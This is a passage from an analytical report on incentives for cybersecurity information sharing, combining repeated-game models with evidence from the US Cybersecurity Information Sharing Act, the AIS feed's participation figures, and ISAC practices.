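In the last row, the group expels honest firms so often that membership isn't worth protecting, however patient a firm is. The folk theorem still applies to that rating, but firms would need a scheme that shifts benefits between members instead of destroying those benefits.

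Inaccurate ratings also make payments less effective. If the authority pays p to every firm with a good rating, honesty raises a firm's expected payment by only (α − ε)p. With the rating in the third row, a payment of 1 adds only 0.4 to the incentive to be honest.

### Private suspicions

Without a public rating, each firm can act only on its own suspicions. Suppose B conceals a breach and only C suspects it. If C stops sending intelligence to B, B loses 1 a month, less than the 1.5 it saves. If C stops sharing with everyone, D may conclude that C is cheating and stop sharing too.

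Naghizadeh and Liu's remedy is a platform on which every firm announces its suspicions at the end of each period, creating a public signal. A 1998 theorem by Kandori and Matsushima shows that sufficiently patient firms can again sustain nearly full sharing, provided there are at least three of them. To keep the announcements honest, the scheme makes a firm's future payoff independent of what it says about others. The firm then has no reason to lie, but it also gains nothing by telling the truth, so it could stay silent if investigating or complaining takes even a little effort or money.

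Retaliation is one such drawback. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) cites evidence that eBay sellers gave bad ratings to buyers who had rated them badly. In 2008 eBay changed its system so that only sellers received ratings. A sharing group can't separate the two roles as neatly, because every firm both supplies and uses intelligence.

Several opinions can be more accurate than one. Naghizadeh and Liu's proof uses a single announcement chosen at random, and they leave the best way of combining announcements to later work. Suppose four firms judge the fifth, each with the 60% and 20% rates from the table, and the group acts if at least two are suspicious. The group then catches about 82% of concealment and wrongly suspects about 18% of honest firms. Under the expulsion rule, the smallest sufficient δ falls from 0.68 to 0.53. This improvement depends on the four firms making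 independent mistakes, but firms that look at the same outward signs may well make the same mistakes.

### Many possible outcomes

Neither theorem shows that firms will start sharing. If every firm expects the others to withhold forever, withholding is best at any δ, so no sharing remains an equilibrium. Lopsided arrangements are also possible. In the two-firm game with a gain of 5 and a loss of 2, A could share every month while B shares every other month. A would average 0.5 a month and B would average 4. Both do better than the zero they would get without sharing, so sufficiently patient firms could sustain an arrangement very close to this.

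Laboratory experiments give little reason to assume that players will find the best equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined experiments in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, usually for a random number of rounds. By the seventh game, 49% cooperated in the opening round when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it could not. Sufficient patience therefore made cooperation much more common, but about half the players still defected.

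In experiments, people cooperated more when cooperating was less risky. Dal Bó and Fréchette consider a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate until betrayed or to defect from the start. In the two-firm sharing game, a firm with this belief will share only if δ is at least 2L/(G + L), which is 0.57 with these numbers. Sharing can be an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.4. At that δ, a payment of 0.75 to each firm would be enough to make such a firm willing to share. An authority might therefore have reason to pay even when repetition alone could sustain sharing. Cooperation was still far from universal in some experiments that met the stricter condition.

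### Cutting off one firm

The rule used to derive the patience condition punishes every firm for one firm's offence or, when ratings are imperfect, for one mistaken rating. If a rating wrongly suspects 5% of honest firms each month, a group of five will have at least one false alarm in 23% of months, and sharing will last 4.4 months on average. In a group of 20, it will last 1.6 months. Wolitzky's survey reports that when observation is noisy, collective punishment works in large groups only if δ is implausibly close to 1. Individual punishment is more practical because a system that rates each member separately produces more information as the group grows.

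Excluding only the offender is just as strong a threat, since the offender loses all its partners' intelligence either way. *Cooperation and punishment mechanisms in uncertain and dynamic networks* (2022) describes how removing links lets cooperators shun defectors while staying connected to one another. To do this, firms must be able to choose who receives their reports, but in the earlier model each firm makes a single choice for all its neighbours. On a shared portal, the operator can close the offender's account.

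After a firm is expelled, the others can keep sharing only if they still have enough partners. If A to E expel one member, the remaining four have three partners each and need a δ of at least 0.5. With a δ of 0.4, five firms can sustain sharing but four cannot, so expelling one ends sharing for all of them.

The shape of the network also matters. *Social Capital and Social Quilts* (Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan, 2012) studies people who exchange favours too rarely for any pair to sustain the exchange alone. Any two people exchanging favours have a friend in common in arrangements that survive renegotiation and whose failures stay local. A and F have no common neighbours, unlike every pair among A to E, so nobody else is well placed to punish either of them for cheating the other.

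Permanent exclusion can also discourage firms from reporting an offender. In *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, Ali and Miller (2016) give an example with three partners, Ann, Bob and Carol, who meet privately in pairs. If Ann cheats Bob and he tells Carol, both will shun Ann forever. Bob then has less to lose by cheating, because he has already lost Ann as a partner. He does better to say nothing and cheat Carol while she still trusts him. Ali and Miller prove that permanent exclusion therefore supports no more cooperation than each pair could manage alone.

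Temporary exclusion can do better, because Bob wants to be in good standing when Ann returns. The problem disappears if everybody can see when members meet and the members can prove what happened, so it is more serious for telephone calls between firms than for a portal that records every post. *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller, 2022), a later paper, shows that the need for honest reporting limits the volume of trade when both sides are tempted to cheat, but not when only one side is. Firms that exchange intelligence are in the first, harder case, since either can withhold it.

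Suspensions can be short if detection is reliable. In the group of A to E, a suspended firm loses 2.5 a month. At a δ of 0.9, a one-month suspension costs it 2.25 in present value, more than the 1.5 it saved by withholding. At a δ of 0.5, two months are enough.

The Euro Cyber Resilience Board's *Cyber Information & Intelligence Sharing Initiative* (2020) sets out how a group of European financial infrastructures and central banks deals with offending members in stages, under rules that are not legally binding. A member can complain in confidence to the secretariat, which investigates and may warn the offender and ask it to improve its participation. If the problem continues, the whole community discusses it, and as a last resort a majority can vote to expel the offender. The expelled firm loses access to the technical platforms and must delete the data it obtained. The other members must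 cover its share of the service providers' fees for the full years left in the contract, which gives them a financial reason to vote against expulsion.

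## Evidence from laws, sharing schemes and interviews

The United States has tried to increase sharing mainly by making it legally safer. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives legal protection to organisations that share threat intelligence with one another or with the government. It does not pay them to share or require them to do so.

### Legal protection as a cut in costs

The Act shields a firm from liability for sharing if the firm follows its rules. It also exempts sharing from antitrust law, which might otherwise treat an exchange between competitors as collusion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Federal and state disclosure laws don't apply to the shared information, so a rival can't obtain a firm's report by requesting it from the government. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA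 2015 Through September* also lists protection for attorney–client privilege and priority over state law. In exchange, the firm must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

In the models, removing legal risk works like a uniform payment that costs the authority nothing. Suppose legal risk makes up 0.5 of the 1.5 that sharing costs each of the six firms. With reciprocity, removing that risk lets firm F break even, and full sharing becomes an equilibrium without any payment. If firms receive intelligence whether or not they share, each still loses 1 by sharing, so none does. In either case, a firm would still lose by being the first to share.

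A law could therefore remove a real cost and have no visible effect. Nobody has measured how much of the cost is legal risk.

### Two lapses and a stopgap

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, which ended on 30 September 2025. On 12 November Congress renewed it to 30 January 2026, after which it lapsed again for a few days. Both lapses coincided with government shutdowns, as JD Supra's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* recounts. The president signed the next renewal on 3 February, and it applied retroactively from the original expiry date. In September a stopgap funding package moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) still gave that date on 23 November, and no further extension appears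 to have followed by early December.

On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators of the annual defence bill to include a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law. Starks (2026) describes their letter in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Part of their argument is that advanced AI systems can find and exploit software flaws "at machine speed", which leaves little time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack. They add that AI tools make sophisticated attacks cheaper and let threats adapt as they spread. Defenders must therefore share information faster, which the groups say depends on legal certainty.

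The first half of this argument is persuasive, but it also implies that a slow sharing group may have less reason to exist than before. If attacks move faster, a prompt report becomes more valuable and a late one becomes nearly worthless. The link to legal certainty is harder to judge. A lawyer who must approve each report can easily delay it by a day. An automated feed of addresses needs no such approval once the firm has agreed to join it, so the law probably matters most for the detailed reports that people write.

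The Act may also need new definitions, since it doesn't specifically mention AI. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance said the Act should cover threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another on its answers. He thought the existing wording could arguably cover much of what firms need.

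Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, will support a long-term renewal of the Act only with an amendment that stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His objection has little to do with threat intelligence. It concerns the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which shares its initials with the Act, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of conflating the two. The Trump administration's cyber officials want a straightforward extension. The House version of the defence bill contains one for ten years, but the Senate version does not. Starks notes that a change in the committee's leadership could break the deadlock in 2027.

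### What changed when the protections lapsed

Before the first lapse, experts warned that information sharing would cease, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute. A year later, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more.

The reciprocal model predicts roughly this for a well-connected group. If losing legal protection raises the cost from 1 back to 1.5, F drops out, but A to E still gain 2.5 each. They would stop only if the cost rose above 4. A firm considering its first exchange, with one or two partners, has much less to gain in return for the legal risk. In a ring, where every firm has only two partners, a similar rise could end sharing altogether.

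Daniel's impression is weak evidence, however. His members are security vendors that have agreed to contribute a minimum amount, so they were among the least likely firms to stop. Neither lapse was a good test of whether firms share less without the protections. During the first, Peters introduced a bill to restore the protections retroactively, and firms could reasonably have expected them to be restored. Information that firms had shared before the expiry date stayed protected. The second lapse lasted three days, which was probably too short for legal departments to rewrite their policies.

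The shutdowns make the law's effect even harder to isolate, because they disrupted the government agencies that exchange information with firms. Daniel also said that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the year, which he attributed to cuts in staff and funding. Comparing American and foreign firms in the same sharing group would help, since both received fewer alerts but only the American firms depended mainly on the Act. This would require a group willing to release its members' reporting records.

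### Whether the Act increased sharing at all

Sedenberg and Dempsey (2018), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures*, interviewed 16 practitioners and experts and concluded that the law "did little to improve the state of information sharing". Companies had repeatedly told Congress that liability discouraged them from sharing, and Congress believed them. Congress paid much less attention to whether firms trusted the recipients, got anything in return or received useful reports.

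Firms had reason to ask for legal protection even if liability was not the main obstacle, much as F has reason to exaggerate its costs to an authority offering payments. Several interviewees gave other reasons for not sharing. Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance had made them wary of sharing with any US agency, and they feared bad publicity if customers found out. Some also complained about the technical work needed to connect to the government's system.

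Interviews are a good way to learn about reasons like these, but they can't show how much firms would have shared without the Act. The Act was also less than three years old when the study appeared.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, takes a more favourable view. Its *Cybersecurity* (2025) found that policies and actions under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing between federal agencies and others. It notes that organisations outside the federal government previously had no readily available way to share, and that the Act led to automated tools.

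But the Department of Homeland Security was already building its main tool under other legal powers, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sedenberg and Dempsey list many exchanges that existed before 2015, including the sector ISACs, regional groups run by the Secret Service, and an arrangement between antivirus companies to swap virus signatures. So at least some of the sharing under the Act would have happened anyway.

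In IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), inspectors general from several departments concluded that sharing had improved over 2023 and 2024. They mainly checked whether agencies had adequate procedures, classified information correctly and removed personal details. An agency can do all of that while firms send it very little, so the participation figures are a better guide to how much is shared.

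### Participation in the government's free feed

Homeland Security built the Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) system. A participant signs an agreement and connects a server, which then exchanges indicators with CISA's server automatically. Membership is free and contributing is voluntary, so a participant can use everything in the public collection without contributing, as in the free-riding model.

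The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General. Non-federal participants include firms, ISACs, state and local governments, and foreign partners.

| Year | Federal participants | Non-federal participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
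| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

The Act provided the same protections throughout these years. It may have been necessary for the growth up to 2020, but it can't explain why half of the non-federal participants had gone a year later.

The auditors blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. A 2024 audit had already made this criticism, as The Record reported, and CISA had not finished acting on it a year later. Poor outreach explains slow growth more easily than it explains such a sudden loss. The quality of the information may also have played a part. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving it in 2019 and 2020, when numbers were still rising.

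The volume of indicators depended on very few contributors. It fell by more than 90% in 2022 because one federal agency, which had been supplying about nine million indicators, stopped. It recovered in 2024 because one private company joined. That company, which runs a security platform and passes on what its customers contribute, supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The totals add the collections together, so an indicator that went into both appears to count twice.

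This pattern resembles free riding among firms with very different costs. Once a platform has automated its reports, sending another million indicators costs it almost nothing, while a manufacturer still has to pay an analyst. But the auditors don't report how many participants contributed nothing, so this is only suggestive evidence of free riding. The totals also count indicators without measuring their quality.

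The 2022 departure comes close to the test described earlier for telling coordination problems from free riding, in which a major contributor stops sharing for an outside reason. Non-federal participation fell from 117 to 71 the next year, but it had fallen much further in 2021, when the feed still carried nearly ten million indicators. When volume rose tenfold in 2024, only 16 more non-federal participants joined. Members apparently wanted something other than more indicators from AIS. The auditors also don't say why the agency left, so it may have been responding to the same problems as the other participants.

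The auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and ten replied, all private organisations. Those ten found the system useful, but participants who had stopped paying attention to it were presumably less likely to answer.

CISA officials told the auditors that users had less trouble with the volume of data than with picking out what was relevant to their own sector. Some users avoided unsorted data altogether, and AIS had no collections restricted to a single sector. AIS links every participant to every other, but many of those links carry little of value, so counting them would make firms look far better connected than they are.

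### Small groups inside large ones

The financial sector's ISAC, FS-ISAC, is the usual example of success. It had 7,000 members in October 2017. But by 2016, eight of the largest US banks had formed their own sub-group, one of about two dozen within or associated with FS-ISAC. Sedenberg and Dempsey suggest there may be a trade-off between size and trust.

A risk of leaks that grows with each reader could explain this, but a fixed cost of sharing doesn't. Suppose sharing is reciprocal, a small member's intelligence is worth 0.005 to a large bank on average, and each extra reader adds 0.01 to the bank's expected losses. Opening an exchange to 7,000 small members would then give the bank intelligence worth 35 but add 70 to its expected losses. The bank would do better to keep its most sensitive reports within the sub-group and send routine indicators to everyone.

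The models are better at predicting who forms these groups. Large banks trade with one another constantly, so an attack on one is a problem for the rest. One interviewee said that banks need their competitors because "they're on the other ends of the trades". Banks therefore have a selfish reason to warn one another, like the organisations that depend on a supplier in the simulation by Garrido-Pelaz and colleagues. FS-ISAC also benefited early on from the industry's concentration in New York, where security staff at different banks knew one another personally.

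Those personal ties complicate any scheme that pays firms according to their position in a network. In some small, closely vetted groups, the members are individuals, who stay members when they change jobs. If an analyst leaves F for a new employer, F may lose its only link while its software, industry and size stay the same. An authority that had mapped the network from shared technology would still count the link and set F's payment too low.

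Interviews and membership counts can't establish that trust caused any of these groups to succeed, because firms may have come to trust one another as a result of sharing going well. But banks did choose small groups, at some trouble, and that choice is better evidence than an opinion about what they would like.

### Contribution rules, fees and public money

Some private exchanges have tried requiring members to contribute. Sedenberg and Dempsey class the Cyber Threat Alliance with Facebook's ThreatExchange as closed groups with reciprocal sharing, in which contracts control what members may do with the information. The Alliance requires more reciprocity than AIS because it sets a minimum contribution, so a member can't openly take information without sharing any.

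The rule does not explain all of the sharing in the group, because a vendor that already collects a lot of intelligence can easily meet a minimum and has more reason to join. A better comparison would follow the same firms before and after a group introduced such a rule and check whether they met it with useful reports or padding.

The government has also moved slowly towards compulsion. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires certain organisations to tell the government about cyber incidents and ransom payments. Bureaucracy Times reports that CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, which has been under White House review since 1 October 2026. The mandate has therefore produced no results yet to compare with those of Ni and colleagues' simulated mandates. It will also test something slightly different, because organisations must report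 past incidents to one agency, whereas the information-sharing Act covers a continuous exchange in every direction. The Congressional Research Service lists compulsory sharing under that Act as an option for Congress, perhaps only for security companies and cloud providers that gather intelligence from many customers. Judging by the AIS figures, a mandate on a few such companies could produce most of the volume.

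Public money has mostly paid for the systems used to share information. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, according to DHS OIG, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants. Some participants are ISACs that can pass the intelligence on, so the cost per organisation reached is probably much lower. This spending doesn't depend on whether a participant contributes, and it lowers the cost of receiving information, which is not the problem in the free-riding model.

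In 2025 the federal government stopped funding the ISAC that serves state and local governments, and the ISAC moved to paid membership. A fee for access gives members no reason to contribute, as in the earlier models of membership fees. It also drives out members that value the service at less than the fee, which may include towns with no security staff to use it. If some of those members had been contributing, their departure would make the service worth less to the rest, as in the exchange that Tosh and colleagues modelled.

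The Act first lapsed in the same year as this change, so a fall in reports from members would not by itself show which was responsible. Records broken down by size of government would help to separate the two effects, since the lapse affected all members, while a fee tends to burden small governments most.

A proposed US tax credit for organisations that join sharing bodies would have the opposite effect on membership but the same weakness. Suppose membership costs 1, sharing costs a further 1.5, and the credit repays the full membership fee. Joining is then free, but a member that only reads reports still saves 1.5 by not contributing. The credit could therefore double an ISAC's membership without increasing the number of reports. Tying the credit to contributions would correct this, but tax officials would have to decide which reports deserve it.

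### A platform with payments, a rating and a label

The most direct evidence on paying for reports comes from the later stages of Reittinger, Grill and Pernul's study. After their 15 interviews, they built a working platform based on what the interviewees had asked for.

Its first feature is sharing within a community whose members a firm knows. Interviewees also wanted anonymity, which is still possible because a firm can know who belongs to the group without knowing who sent a particular report. Sharing within a known group also makes it easier to comply with the EU's data protection rules. A reputation system helps members judge what they receive, and the platform suggests a price for each report so that analysts spend less time working one out.

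Members pay one another for reports under pseudonyms. They make regular deposits, which keeps them from running out of money to buy intelligence. Members can also display a public label showing customers and business partners that they are active in preventing attacks.

The label gives customers a way to find out which firms share, which Gal-Or and Ghose's model lacks. The researchers interviewed security professionals, not customers, so the interviews don't show whether customers would care. If the label depended on the number of reports, firms would again have an incentive to send useless ones.

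Payments in this design address doubts about the benefit of sharing, but not distrust, which was the most common concern. The researchers tried to reduce distrust by letting firms choose their community and see other members' reputations. An authority could in principle pay a firm enough to outweigh its fear of leaks, but this might cost much more than letting the firm choose who receives its information. In the earlier example, A expected to lose 4 if its competitor E learned about its defences. If the other five firms share, A needs a payment of at least 0.5 to share with all of them, but it gains 2.5 without any payment if it can leave E out.

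The researchers had planned to watch a community use the platform for several months, but privacy constraints made this infeasible. Instead, 14 professionals tried it in individual sessions and reported being more willing to share. Eleven of them had taken part in the original interviews, so most were judging a platform based partly on their own suggestions. No comparison group used a version without payments. The sessions therefore show that professionals find such a platform acceptable, but not that payments would lead anyone to send more intelligence, or how large the payments would need to be.

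The sample may also have over-represented firms that already share information. These firms have overcome the obstacles that payments are meant to remove, so their opinions may be a poor guide to the views of the firms an authority most needs to persuade.

### How a field test of network payments might work

No published study appears to have tested payments based on firms' positions in a real sharing network. The existing schemes described here subsidise access, impose contribution rules or let buyers pay for individual reports, but none bases a firm's payment on the number or value of its neighbours. There is therefore no direct field evidence for the theory's central claims, that isolated firms need the most money and that an offer just below the minimum can fail completely.

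An ordinary randomised trial could easily give the wrong answer. In the ring of ten firms where sharing costs 3 and each neighbour's intelligence is worth 1, offering every firm 1 can sustain sharing by all ten. If researchers instead tossed a coin for each firm and paid only the winners, a single unpaid firm would be enough to make all ten stop sharing, as before. Sharing could last only if all ten firms won the toss, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, the researchers would find no difference between paid and unpaid firms and conclude that payments do not work.

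The trial should therefore assign whole groups to be paid or unpaid. FS-ISAC's couple of dozen sub-groups suggest the right scale, although a bank that belongs to several would make the comparison less clear. The groups would also have to start with the same level of sharing. A payment large enough to keep an active group sharing may not get sharing started in a group where nobody has yet shared, and averaging the two results would hide both.

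To test whether a network-based scheme is better than a uniform one, researchers could give both the same budget. In the earlier example, where nine firms are all linked to one another and a tenth is linked to only one of them, a payment of 0.5 to the tenth firm is enough to make it share. Splitting that budget equally gives each firm 0.05, which is too little to bring in the tenth. But the other nine firms would share under either scheme, so researchers would need many groups to detect the difference. They would learn more per group from networks with a hub and many isolated firms, where a small shortfall in the payment can end all sharing.

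Measuring the result would be harder than assigning the payments. A count of indicators can be badly misleading, as AIS shows, because a single automated contributor could outweigh every other firm in the trial. Researchers would need to count reports that were new to the recipients and later proved correct, and track which members received them. They would also need the firms' cooperation, which has been scarce. When government auditors approached AIS participants with questions about the free service, fewer than one in 13 were willing to answer.
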